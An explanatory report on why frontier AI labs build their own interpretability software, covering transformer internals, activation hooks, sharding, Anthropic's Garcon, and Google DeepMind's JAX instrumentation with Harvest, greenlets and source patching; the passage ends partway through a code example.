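# Why frontier AI labs build their own interpretability tools instead of adopting open libraries

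## What interpretability software does, and what has to be explained

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. For language models, it depends on software that can read and replace the numbers at a chosen point inside the model while it processes text. Academic groups and volunteers maintain open libraries for this, such as TransformerLens and NNsight. Researchers use them mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (here mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), keep the parameters of their leading models private. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described their own tools for looking inside these models. Labs have rarely explained publicly why they do not run the open libraries on their own models. Four possible explanations are the size of the models,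 their proprietary architectures, security, and the programming framework a lab already uses.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Software matters most for the testing, because a test usually means changing a part and observing the effect.

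### From text to prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass. Most current models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described their forward pass in a way that suits interpretability. Later work has largely kept its vocabulary.

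The model begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This is the embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward layer handles each token's vector on its own. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

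x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_out = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

The running sum is the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream works as a channel between early and late layers. After the last block, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into a score for each vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a standard function converts them to probabilities. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each layer.)

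The feed-forward layer needs a closer look. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for each value just after the non-linear function. If n₁ is the value of neuron 1 and w₁ is the row of the second matrix that belongs to it, then

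FeedForward(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

with one term per neuron. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a stream of 4,096 numbers goes with a sum of 16,384 terms.

### One small experiment

An activation is any intermediate value the model computes, and an intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run. The example used for each tool will be setting neuron 123 of the feed-forward layer in block 4 to zero and comparing the outputs with those of an unmodified run. It comes from *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes Anthropic's internal tool of that name.

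In the formula above, this deletes only the term n₁₂₃w₁₂₃. Garcon's version zeroes the value just before the non-linear function. The usual non-linear functions map zero to zero, so the effect is the same.

Part of the effect is easy to calculate without intervening. The deleted term would have passed through the stream to the unembedding and added a fixed amount to each logit. If the neuron's value is 2 and its row contributes 0.3 per unit to a token's score, deleting it lowers that score by 0.6, ignoring the final rescaling. But every later block also takes its input from the changed stream, so its output changes too. Ferrando and colleagues cite cases where later components partly compensate for a missing one. Measuring the total effect requires rerunning the model with the change in place, so the software has to write activations as well as read them.

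In plain PyTorch, on an open-weight Llama model, the experiment takes a few lines:

```python
def zero_neuron(module, args):
    args[0][:, :, 123] = 0

before = model(tokens).logits
layer = model.model.layers[4].mlp.down_proj
handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_neuron)
after = model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The function `zero_neuron` is a hook, a user-supplied function that the program calls at a marked place in the model. Here it runs just before `down_proj`, Llama's name for the second feed-forward matrix, whose input is the list of neuron values. PyTorch also has hooks that run after a module. According to PyTorch's reference entry for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, such a hook returns either nothing or a new value that replaces the module's output. Python counts from zero, so "block 4" is the fifth block.

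Writing the code requires knowing that Llama's code has a part called `down_proj` and where it sits. In the common code for GPT-2, the corresponding matrix is called `c_proj` and sits inside `transformer.h[4]`. Much of what an interpretability library offers is a way to avoid dealing with these differences in names and locations.

Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. It can push the model into a state that no real text would produce, so researchers often substitute the neuron's average value or its value on a different text. A single neuron is often a poor unit of study, too. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers still intervene on neurons, and *Weight Patching* (2026) uses attention heads and individual neurons as its basic units. These choices hardly matter for comparing software, because a tool that can do this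 experiment can do most others of the same kind.

Some other uses put heavier demands on the tool:

- **Gradients.** A gradient measures how much an output would change for a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying neuron 123's gradient by minus its value estimates the effect of zeroing it, and a single backward pass through the network gives such estimates for all neurons together. The program must keep the intermediate values that the backward pass needs, which costs memory.
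- **Linear probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for example to tell whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. (In Garcon, "probe" means a hook, which is a different thing.)
- **Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Training it requires activation harvesting, the collection of activations over a large body of text. A vector of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes about 8 kilobytes, so a billion tokens from one point in one layer fill roughly 8 terabytes.

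### What the model runs on

Every interpretability tool is built on a framework for writing neural networks, and the two main ones handle hooks very differently. By default, PyTorch runs operations one by one as ordinary Python code, so a hook can run between two of them. JAX, which Google developed, is fast because it converts a function into a fixed list of operations and then compiles the list for the chip. In an example from JAX's *Just-in-time compilation* guide, this cut the time for one small function on a million numbers from 5.67 to 0.66 milliseconds.

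The conversion assumes pure functions, which only compute a result from their inputs. The same guide includes a function that also appends its input to a global list. The append runs once, during conversion, when the input is a placeholder with no numeric value, and it is missing from the converted program. A simple hook that saves activations does the same kind of append. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, notes more generally that hooks rely on global state that is hard to combine with JAX's functional style. Workarounds, such as having the model return the activation as an extra output, require access to the model code or a different library design.

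A framework supplies operations, and the model code comes from elsewhere. For open-weight models, it usually comes from Hugging Face's *Transformers*, a library that defines each architecture once, in PyTorch, for other programs to build on. Those programs include inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which run a trained model fast for many requests at once. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) object in *NNsight and NDIF* that engines like vLLM let users send text in and get text out but not inspect or change anything in between. A frontier lab has its own model code and often its own inference engine, and outsiders cannot see either.

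Large models also have to be sharded, meaning split across many chips. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, running a model of 530 billion parameters takes one terabyte of GPU memory, which means at least thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. The split can place whole layers on different machines, with block 4 on one and block 40 on another, or it can divide individual layers across chips. If eight chips share a layer's 16,384 neurons equally, neuron 123 is on the first chip, but neuron 5,000 is on the third, where its local number is 904. A hook written for a single machine would change the wrong neuron or fail. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts. "Neuron 123 of block 4" is then ambiguous without the expert's number, and different experts may sit on different chips.

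### Which tools the question is about

The question is why frontier labs study their unreleased models with their own interpretability software when they could run an open library on those models. The phrase "the labs' tools" can mean several things, so it is easy to answer a different question by accident.

Anthropic described its tool Garcon in December 2021 but never released it. Elhage and colleagues call the code "very tied" to Anthropic's model code and infrastructure. Their description is direct evidence of what one lab needed at that date, but not of what Anthropic runs today. Garcon predates TransformerLens (2022) and NNsight, so Anthropic could not have rejected those libraries when it built Garcon. This report still has to explain why Anthropic did not switch later.

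Penzai is a JAX library whose code Johnson published while at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It loads the open-weight models Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes it as not an officially supported Google product. Johnson's affiliation does not show that Google DeepMind uses Penzai on Gemini, its main line of closed-weight models.

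The question concerns the tools that labs now run on their unreleased models, which are the least documented. What is true of Garcon or Penzai may also be true of these tools, but that needs separate evidence.

### What each reason predicts

Labs have rarely said directly why they build their own tools, so the practical way to test each of the four reasons is to ask what labs would do if that reason were decisive.

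If labs build their own tools only because open libraries cannot handle models spread over many machines, we should expect them to still use open libraries on their own small models that fit on one machine. They should also have no reason to keep a separate tool once open software can run models of the size they need.

Proprietary architecture is a bigger obstacle to using some libraries than others. TransformerLens in its original form reimplements the model's computation, so a lab with an unusual design would have to write and maintain a private reimplementation. NNsight leaves the model's existing code in place and attaches access points from outside, so the lab would need at most a short private file listing where the model's parts are. If architecture were the deciding factor, labs should avoid libraries that reimplement the model and have little objection to those that work with its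 existing code.

A lab may have two security concerns about using an open interpretability library. The first is sending its model to someone else's server, which rules out a shared remote service but not a copy of the library on the lab's own machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that vendors may want to keep parameters secret, and argue that companies could still support their system under such conditions. The second concern is running outside code next to the model's weights. But a lab that uses PyTorch already runs a very large amount of public code there, so this concern could be decisive only if the lab had stricter rules for interpretability libraries than for PyTorch.

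If framework lock-in explains why labs build their own tools, a lab that works in PyTorch should use PyTorch libraries. A lab that works in JAX should use a JAX library such as Penzai, or write its own if none is good enough.

| If this were decisive | Lab's own small models | Lab's own largest models | Small open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Open library | Internal tool | Open library |
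| Proprietary architecture | Open library if the design is standard | Internal tool, or a wrapping library with a private adapter | Open library |
| Security (outside code near weights) | Internal tool | Internal tool | Open library |
| Framework lock-in | Open library if the lab uses PyTorch | Open library if the lab uses PyTorch | Open library, since PyTorch code exists |

The last column is the same in every row, so a paper in which lab researchers use TransformerLens on a small Gemma or Llama model is weak evidence for any of the four reasons, although such papers are the easiest to find. Better evidence comes from what labs do with their own small models, what a lab that works in PyTorch chooses, and whether anything changed at the labs after open libraries became able to run very large models.

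## Anthropic's account of Garcon

Anthropic built Garcon because its researchers' workflow only suited small models. They wrote experiments in notebooks, which are interactive documents that run code one cell at a time, and accessed activations with PyTorch hooks like the one shown earlier. This fails when a model is too large for one machine, and in the Garcon document of December 2021, Elhage and colleagues write that there was "no obvious way to translate that workflow" to such models. With Garcon, researchers still work in a notebook, but it sends requests to a server in Anthropic's cluster that runs the model.

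### The neuron experiment in Garcon

A session starts from a snapshot, a saved copy of a model's parameters in Anthropic's storage. One command launches a server for it:

```
python -m garcon.launch --snapshot PATH-TO-MODEL --name my-garcon
```

The researcher supplies only the path and a name. Garcon detects the model's configuration and the number of GPUs automatically. The experiment from the previous section, which sets neuron 123 of block 4 to zero, then looks like this in the notebook:

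```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")
tokens = rmodel.encode("The bridge is in San Francisco")

def zero_neuron(save_ctx, tensor):
    tensor[:, :, 123] = 0
    return tensor

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.4.mlp.pre_activation"]
before = rmodel.forward(tokens)
after = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(zero_neuron)])
```

The "r" in `rmodel` stands for "remote". `forward` runs a forward pass and returns the logits for every token, so the difference between `before` and `after` is the neuron's total effect.

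Garcon can read or replace the tensor (array of numbers) computed at a probe point, a named place in the model such as `layers.4.mlp.pre_activation`. A hook, or function attached to a probe point, is called a probe in Garcon. The interface is consistent across Anthropic's models, although the available probe points can vary with a model's architecture and size.

A probe function takes a save context, which is an object on the server where the function can store data, and the tensor at the probe point. Like a PyTorch hook, it returns either a replacement tensor or nothing. To record the neuron values without changing them, the function needs only the line `save_ctx.tensor = tensor`. A later call to `rmodel.recordings()` fetches what the probes have saved, listed by probe point. The server keeps separate recordings for each connection, so several researchers can share one model.

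Probes also work during backward passes, using a loss function that the researcher provides, which allows the gradient estimates described earlier. Researchers can also fetch the model's parameters by name, for example `rmodel.get_parameter('layers.4.mlp.up_proj')`. With the second feed-forward matrix and the unembedding, they can calculate neuron 123's direct contribution to each logit and compare it with the total effect measured in the two forward passes. Researchers could download the same matrices from storage, but Elhage and colleagues found it convenient to have everything in one interface.

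### How the server handles a request

The server runs one process per GPU, and each process has a number, its rank. The intervention on neuron 123 goes through these steps:

1. The notebook packs up the tokens and the function `zero_neuron` and sends them to rank 0, the only process that listens for requests.
2. Rank 0 broadcasts the request to all the other processes.
3. All the processes run the forward pass together. When it reaches block 4, `zero_neuron` runs on the neuron values there.
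4. The processes that hold results send them to rank 0, which returns the logits to the notebook.

The processes have to stay synchronized because they exchange data through collective operations, which all of them must join at the same time. If one process skipped a request, the others would be stuck waiting for it.

The first step relies on a Python package called cloudpickle. Python's standard method for sending objects between programs, pickle, sends only a function's name, which the receiving program must look up. That fails for a function a researcher has defined in a notebook, because the server has no copy of it. Cloudpickle sends the function's code as well. The server will therefore run any code a connected researcher sends, alongside the model's weights, which is a security risk.

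Garcon also hides some of the complications of sharding. When probe points are on different machines, it moves inputs and results between them automatically. Elhage and colleagues give less detail about single layers that span several chips. The line `tensor[:, :, 123] = 0` numbers neurons across the whole layer, so it works for every neuron only if the function receives the whole layer's values. If the function received only one chip's share, the numbering problem described earlier would arise.

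### Why the researcher's code runs on the server

Elhage and colleagues concede that the probe interface is "somewhat unwieldy". To look at one activation, a researcher has to create a probe, run a forward pass and then fetch the recording. They decided against the simpler design of saving every activation during the pass and letting the researcher choose among them afterwards, because of the amount of data.

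A hypothetical model with 32 blocks of 16,384 neurons each would have 524,288 neurons. At two bytes per value, their activations would take up about a megabyte per token, so a 1,000-token text would produce about a gigabyte, not counting the residual stream or the attention layers. Garcon's first design goal was therefore to capture only the activations that a researcher asks for.

The second was to let researchers reduce the data on the server before sending it. They often want only the values at one token, or a summary such as the L2 norm (the length of a vector), which reduces a residual stream of 4,096 numbers to a single number.

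The third goal was to keep data on the server from one forward pass to the next. Elhage and colleagues give the example of searching for the text that activates each neuron most strongly, a common first step in working out what a neuron responds to, which can involve millions of inputs. In the invented model, a million texts of 1,000 tokens each would generate about a petabyte of neuron values. The researcher wants only the ten highest values for each neuron and where they occurred, which take up 63 megabytes at 12 bytes per entry.

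A probe function can keep a running top ten in the save context and discard everything else. A minimal version in Garcon's style (not Anthropic's own code) might be:

```python
def keep_top_ten(save_ctx, tensor):
    new = tensor.flatten(0, 1)               # one row per token
    old = getattr(save_ctx, "top", new[:0])  # empty on the first pass
    save_ctx.top = torch.cat([old, new]).topk(10, dim=0).values
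```

A usable version would also record which text each value came from. The function returns nothing, so the model runs as normal. If every feed-forward layer has a probe like this, each layer's table stays where that layer runs, and the researcher fetches the tables once at the end. Elhage and colleagues say that sending full activations back for every input would make this kind of computation "orders of magnitude slower".

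For the many experiments that need none of this, Anthropic had a simpler wrapper, `easy_garcon`, for studying one text at a time. Elhage and colleagues likened the probe interface to assembly language and expected to build more convenient layers on top of it.

### A small tool on a large foundation

Garcon's implementation was about 1,000 lines of code. Line counts measure effort poorly, but a tool of that size is a modest project for a company that trains large language models.

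Garcon could be only a thousand lines long because Anthropic already had distributed storage for its models, communication between processes on many GPUs, and model code that could run across several machines. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Garcon builds heavily on this infrastructure. An outside library could have replaced only those thousand lines, which took the least work. Anthropic's engineers would still have had to connect the library to their storage, cluster and model code, and the connecting code might well have been as long as Garcon itself. Elhage and colleagues do not make this argument, but it is probably the best explanation their account offers for building the tool in-house. The explanation involves both scale and proprietary architecture, but it does not assume that either made an outside library unusable.

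Anthropic also had little to adopt in 2021, before TransformerLens and NNsight existed. Garcon's interface later heavily inspired TransformerLens's core features, according to that library's documentation. Elhage and colleagues hoped their design would be useful to other labs and invited people at those labs to get in touch if they wanted to build "something similar". They seem to have assumed that each lab would write its own tool.

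Of the four reasons, Elhage and colleagues mention only scale when they state the problem, but scale does not fully explain how Anthropic used Garcon. By December 2021, the company's interpretability researchers were using it for "essentially all" of their work, including work on models small enough to run inside a notebook, where ordinary hooks would have been enough. Elhage and colleagues say that Garcon had the same interface for every model and that it saved waiting. Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU can be slow, so researchers kept servers running for the models they used most and connected to them when needed. A server launched from a notebook took its name from the model's path, so running the same cell again reconnected to it, and it shut down after an hour without use. Other teams at Anthropic also used Garcon to explore models informally.

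Anthropic used Garcon instead of open software even on its small models, so scale does not fully explain its choice, although the open alternative in 2021 was PyTorch's basic hooks and not a full interpretability library. Once a lab has a tool for its largest models, using it on the small ones takes little extra work and saves researchers from learning a second interface. An open library that appears later may run small models well, but it has to be enough of an improvement on them to justify the switch.

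### Anthropic's interpretability engineering since 2021

The 2021 document is good evidence of why Anthropic built Garcon, but the code could have changed completely since then. Anthropic's later descriptions of its engineering, mostly in appendices and job advertisements, suggest that reading and changing activations became one part of a much larger system.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Their autoencoders approximate an activation vector x as

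x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction and b is a fixed vector. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, but the software still had to store all the directions. Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size. If its residual stream had 4,096 dimensions, the directions would take up 137 billion parameters, and the part of the autoencoder that computes the feature strengths would take up as many again. At two bytes each, that is about 550 gigabytes, enough to fill seven 80-gigabyte GPUs. The autoencoder would itself be a large model in need of sharding, and Templeton and colleagues did write code to split theirs across chips.

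Their interventions also required more than the neuron experiment does. At every token, they split the activation vector into the autoencoder's approximation x̂ and the remaining error, set one feature to a chosen strength, recalculated x̂, added the error back and ran the later layers. Garcon's probes already let a researcher replace an activation, but here the replacement comes from a second large network that has to run in the middle of the first.

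The paper's list of contributions shows how the engineering work was divided. One entry credits Andy Jones with extending the infrastructure "to record and inject activations into the model", which is the kind of work Garcon was built for. Much of the rest concerns other things:

- a system for running cluster jobs that depend on one another
- activation harvesting for much larger datasets, and shuffling the results
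- loading data fast enough to keep training supplied
- visualisations for millions of features
- a server for the autoencoder and an interface for steering the model

An open library for reading and changing activations would have replaced little of this. Public code existed for some of the rest. Templeton and colleagues cite `dictionary_learning`, an open repository for training sparse autoencoders, so they knew of at least one alternative.

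"Scaling Monosemanticity" says that Sonnet is proprietary for "both safety and competitive reasons", and so it omits the model's size and the units on some plots. The same concerns would make it hard to publish a tool that depends closely on Anthropic's model code, which helps explain why Anthropic has not released Garcon. They are not a reason to avoid other people's software, however.

The amount of data grew again the following year. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers using sparse features. Each feature takes its input from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones, so training requires activations from the entire model. Collecting them from every layer takes no more computation than collecting from one, but it multiplies the network traffic by the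 number of layers. They optimised their collection code for this case. They write the activations to a distributed file system and load them during training.

Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder run on Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 16 billion tokens. Haiku's dimensions are not public, but for a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers, the inputs and targets would come to about 8 petabytes. Training also has a network bottleneck that an access library would not solve. The features are spread over many chips, and each chip makes a partial prediction from its own features before the chips add their predictions together. For the same amount of computation per chip, a cross-layer transcoder for a model with n layers needs n times as much network bandwidth as transcoders that each handle one layer.

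Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer Anthropic research model. Its size probably would not rule out using an open library, but they describe no separate training setup for it. This evidence is indirect because they mostly describe training the transcoders, not running the underlying model. They estimated that similar work on open-weight models would take outside researchers about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Anthropic later released a separate circuit-tracing library for open-weight models.

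Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026), dated March 7 in one copy, lists "Building Garcon" as a representative project. This is four years after the original document and well after the first open libraries for the same purpose. Engineers may still be developing the tool, or Anthropic may have kept an old example. An earlier version described Garcon as a way to reach a model's internals "from a jupyter notebook". The newer text omits the notebook and refers to instrumenting models to extract their activations.

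According to the 2026 advertisement, the interpretability team runs "a customized inference stack" with services that can edit activations in the middle of a forward pass, and its engineers collect and shuffle petabytes of activations. Anthropic says that engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck, and that the team's methods now contribute to frontier-model safety audits that have deadlines. An open library would have to work with that inference stack and be reliable enough for the audits, and even then it would relieve only part of the bottleneck.

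The earlier version listed experience with "GPUs or Pytorch" as useful, while the later one lists PyTorch on GPUs or JAX on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The interpretability team may use both frameworks, but the list doesn't establish this, because employers often list skills that would transfer to their own systems. If the team does use both, a library that supports only PyTorch would cover only some of its work.

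Security is much more prominent in another advertisement, Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The role is an early hire in a new infrastructure effort, and security comes first among its four areas of work, ahead of privacy, data and computing, and tools for developers. One project is to build "a hardened research environment" where researchers experiment directly on frontier model weights. Anthropic wants it to be secure by default without slowing researchers down. This is evidence that Anthropic takes the security of this work seriously, but the advertisement does not specify which libraries researchers may install there, so it gives no evidence of a ban on outside interpretability software.

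## Google DeepMind's account of instrumenting JAX model code

Anthropic built Garcon because its models had outgrown a single machine. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had different problems, because it works in JAX and other people maintain the model code. Team member János Kramár explained how the team handles both in a note on instrumenting models, which means adding places where researchers can read and change activations. The note appeared in April 2024 in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Most of that update concerns sparse autoencoders, but Google DeepMind presented the note as useful to interpretability researchers in general.

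Kramár sets four goals:

- Flexibility: researchers should be able to make almost any change to a forward pass and calculate gradients for any activation, with an interface as simple as Python allows.
- Nimbleness: the team should be able to instrument a model without adding anything to its main code or maintaining a separate copy.
- Fast compilation: exploratory work in JAX involves a lot of recompiling, and long waits interrupt it.
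- Scalability: if a model can process a large batch or a long text, instrumentation should not get in the way by using too much memory or time.

The last goal assumes that the model already runs at the required size. Garcon mainly coordinated processes on many GPUs, and Kramár's note describes nothing equivalent. One likely reason is that JAX can split a compiled program across many chips while the researcher's code still refers to whole arrays, so neuron 5,000 keeps the same index. Johnson similarly reports that a Penzai tutorial on Gemma 7B runs each step in parallel across several TPUs.

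### Why a JAX hook cannot simply save a value

While converting a function, JAX replaces arrays with placeholders called tracers. According to JAX's *Tracing* guide, a basic tracer carries an array's shape and data type but not its values. Later calls with arrays of the same shape and type run the compiled program instead of the Python code.

A simple hook that saves activations therefore saves a tracer:

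```python
saved = []

@jax.jit
def feed_forward(x):
    neurons = jax.nn.gelu(x @ w_in)
    saved.append(neurons)
    return neurons @ w_out

feed_forward(x)
saved[0] + 1      # UnexpectedTracerError
```

JAX's *Errors* reference calls this a leaked value. JAX raises the error only when later code uses the value, and that code may be far from the line that saved it. The recommended fix is to return the value from the function, but if that function is deep inside a transformer, every function above it has to return the value too.

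Changing an activation is easier than saving one. A hook that sets neuron 123 to zero works because the change becomes one more operation in the list that JAX compiles. But the researcher has to attach the hook before JAX compiles the function, or JAX may reuse the old program without the hook. The hook also can't contain an ordinary condition such as `if neurons.max() > 5`, because there are no values to compare while JAX is building that list, so the researcher has to write the condition as an array operation.

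JAX offers some ways around these restrictions. Its callbacks pass values to ordinary Python code while a compiled program runs, although they may run out of order, according to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints* guide. Leaving a function uncompiled is only a partial solution, because JAX's special loop and branch operations still create tracers.

### Tags and masks

To read activations, Kramár starts with Harvest, part of an open JAX library called Oryx. It requires a tag in the model code at each point of interest:

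```python
neurons = harvest.sow(neurons, name=f"neurons_{layer}", ...)
```

The tag does practically nothing in a normal run. Applying `harvest.harvest` to the forward pass produces a new version that returns the tagged activations along with the logits. This automates JAX's recommended fix for leaked values. A researcher can also supply an array for a tagged activation such as `neurons_4`, and the rest of the model will use that array instead of its own.

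The replacement has to cover the whole array, which is awkward for the neuron experiment. To set neuron 123 to zero, the researcher would also have to supply the correct values of all the other neurons at every token. Kramár gets around this with masked injection, which adds two tagged arrays at each point:

```python
injected = harvest.sow(jnp.zeros_like(neurons), ...)
mask = harvest.sow(jnp.zeros_like(neurons, dtype=bool), ...)
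neurons = jnp.where(mask, injected, neurons)
```

Where the mask is true, the model replaces its own value with the injected one. The mask is false everywhere by default, so the model normally runs unchanged. For the experiment, the researcher supplies a mask that is true only for neuron 123 and leaves the injected values at zero. In a three-neuron layer with values 0.5, 2.0 and 1.2, a mask that is true only for the second neuron would give 0.5, 0 and 1.2.

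Kramár considers this adequate for most day-to-day work. A researcher can make any change at a single point by running the model twice, once to collect the activation and once to inject the altered version. Changes at several points take more runs when they build on one another. For example, a researcher might want to replace every layer's output with a sparse autoencoder's approximation. The first replacement changes the second layer's input, so the researcher has to rerun the model before computing the second replacement, and so on for each layer. A 32-layer model would need 33 runs.

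### A forward pass as a loop

The usual way to avoid the extra runs is to put a hook at each tagged point. Garcon and TransformerLens work this way, as do Haiku and Flax, two JAX libraries for writing neural networks. Kramár accepts that hooks can do everything a researcher needs, but finds them clunkier than necessary and prefers an ordinary loop. In that style, the neuron experiment would be:

```python
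run = instrumented_forward_pass(tokens)
for layer, name, value in run:
    if layer == 4 and name == "neurons":
        run.modified_value = value.at[:, :, 123].set(0)
after = run.retval
```

(JAX arrays cannot change in place, so `.at[...].set(0)` makes an altered copy.)

The loop is easy to read but hard to implement, because the forward pass has to pause midway, let the loop body run and then resume. Python's generators are functions that can pause, but if the pause happens deep inside the model, every function between that point and the loop must also be a generator. Rewriting the model this way would be intrusive and would break assumptions built into JAX and its neural-network libraries. The forward pass could in principle run in a separate thread, but JAX isn't designed for that.

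The team's solution uses an open Python package called greenlet. A greenlet is a running piece of code that can pause at any depth of nested function calls and pass control to another greenlet. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. The loop starts the forward pass inside a greenlet.
2. At each tagged point, the forward pass pauses and hands the loop a layer number, a name and an activation.
3. The loop body runs and can set a replacement value.
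4. The forward pass resumes with the replacement, or with the original activation if there is none.
5. After the last layer the loop ends, and `run.retval` holds the logits.

With this design, a researcher can insert a sparse autoencoder at every layer in one run, because each replacement is ready before the next layer starts.

Greenlets take turns within a single thread, so JAX can compile a function that contains the whole loop, including the operations in its body. Inside a compiled function, though, `value` is still a tracer, and appending it to an outside list causes the same error as before. Researchers still need something like Harvest to get activations out, so greenlets mainly make interventions easier to write.

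Researchers can also compute gradients by placing the entire instrumented forward pass inside JAX's gradient function. Checkpointing, which saves memory by recalculating activations during the backward pass, complicates this because JAX creates separate tracers for the checkpointed part. Kramár again uses Harvest tags to extract the necessary values.

Pausing code at arbitrary points is risky because programmers normally rely on a function finishing before the function that called it, and two forward passes running in alternating greenlets can violate that order. Haiku and Flax keep some information in global state, and Kramár says that interleaving two passes can easily cause "mysterious errors" in them. The team wrote a small wrapper around greenlet that prevents this interleaving and hides the details of switching.

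### Changing model code that other people maintain

Harvest and greenlets both need tags throughout the model code, wherever a researcher may want to read or change something. The tags do almost nothing in a normal run, but Kramár calls adding them a widespread change and writes that the code's maintainers "may need convincing". The maintainers would have to keep the tags working as they develop the model, mostly for the benefit of another team. This reason for the team's design is organisational and has little to do with JAX or the size of the models.

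Kramár considers three ways to proceed without putting tags in the main code. The table compares them with simply asking the maintainers.

| Approach | Maintainers' agreement | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in the main code | Required | Maintainers keep the tags as the code changes |
| Fork (a separate copy) | Not required | The interpretability team merges in upstream changes to keep the copy current |
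| Branch (a parallel version in the same project) | The same people own the branch | Similar to a fork |
| Source patching | Not required | The interpretability team updates patches when the patched lines change, and tests that they still mean the same thing |

The team chose source patching. Each patch is a before-and-after pair. For example, this one adds a tag to the line that adds a feed-forward layer's output to the residual stream:

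```python
PATCHER = Patcher(model_code, Block=[
    "x += mlp_out",
    "x += harvest.sow(mlp_out, name=f'mlp_out_{layer}', ...)",
])
```

When the program runs, the patcher replaces the "before" line in the model's `Block` class with the "after" line. It does this in memory, so the maintainers' files don't change. Researchers can apply the patch temporarily, inside a `with PATCHER:` block, or when Python first imports the model code. Patching at import is more reliable if other parts of the program also refer to the patched class.

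The patcher matches code by comparing abstract syntax trees, the structured form into which Python converts source code before running it. A patch therefore still matches after somebody adds a space or a comment, which would break a plain text search. For example, `x += mlp_out` and `x+=mlp_out  # update stream` produce the same tree.

This makes patches easier to maintain than a fork, because the team can ignore upstream changes that do not affect the patched lines. However, a patch can stop working correctly without raising an error. If the maintainers start rescaling `mlp_out` a few lines earlier, the patch still applies because the patched line has not changed, but researchers are now recording a different quantity. Kramár therefore recommends thorough tests. He also thinks a broken patch should never cause a test to fail for the maintainers, because the interpretability team chose to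 depend on the exact wording of their code.

Maintainers sometimes accept changes that help with instrumentation. For example, a change to Flax lets users modify tagged values through its existing mechanism for intercepting function calls, and Kramár proposed a change to Harvest. But these are general-purpose libraries with many users, and adding dozens of tags to one model's code is probably harder to justify.

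Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind would still have had to connect an open library to its model code, and DeepMind's interpretability team did not control that code.

### Getting one layer out of a compiled loop

Slow compilation is a more technical problem. A transformer's blocks usually have the same structure and differ only in their weights. If the model code runs them in an ordinary Python loop, JAX records every block separately, and a 32-block model becomes a long program that is slow to compile. JAX's `scan` operation avoids this by compiling one block and running it repeatedly. This matters to researchers because they keep changing the text length, the batch size or the activations they want, and each change can require another compilation.

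The function inside a scan returns two things. One is the carry, which goes on to the next step, and the other is an output, which JAX stacks with the outputs of all the other steps. In a transformer, the carry is the residual stream:

```python
def block(x, weights):
    x = x + attention(x, weights)
    neurons = hidden_layer(x, weights)
    x = x + output_layer(neurons, weights)
    return x, neurons

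x, all_neurons = jax.lax.scan(block, x, all_weights)
```

Returning `neurons` as the output, which Harvest has a mode to do automatically, gives the activations, but `all_neurons` then contains the values from every block. With an ordinary Python loop, the compiler can remove any results that the program never uses, so getting block 4 alone takes little memory. Kramár found that the compiler could not do this with a scan and created the full stacked array even when the program needed only one layer.

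The hypothetical model from the previous section has 32 blocks of 16,384 neurons. For a batch of 32 texts with 1,000 tokens each, storing the neuron values of one block at two bytes per value takes about 1 gigabyte, and storing those of all 32 blocks takes about 34 gigabytes. As a result, some experiments that were feasible with the slow-compiling version became impossible on the same hardware.

Kramár's solution is to put the requested activation in the carry. It starts as an array of zeros, and each block passes it on unchanged until the right one overwrites it:

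```python
def block(carry, inputs):
    x, saved = carry
    layer, weights = inputs
    x = x + attention(x, weights)
    neurons = hidden_layer(x, weights)
    saved = jax.lax.cond(layer == 4, lambda: neurons, lambda: saved)
    x = x + output_layer(neurons, weights)
    return (x, saved), None
```

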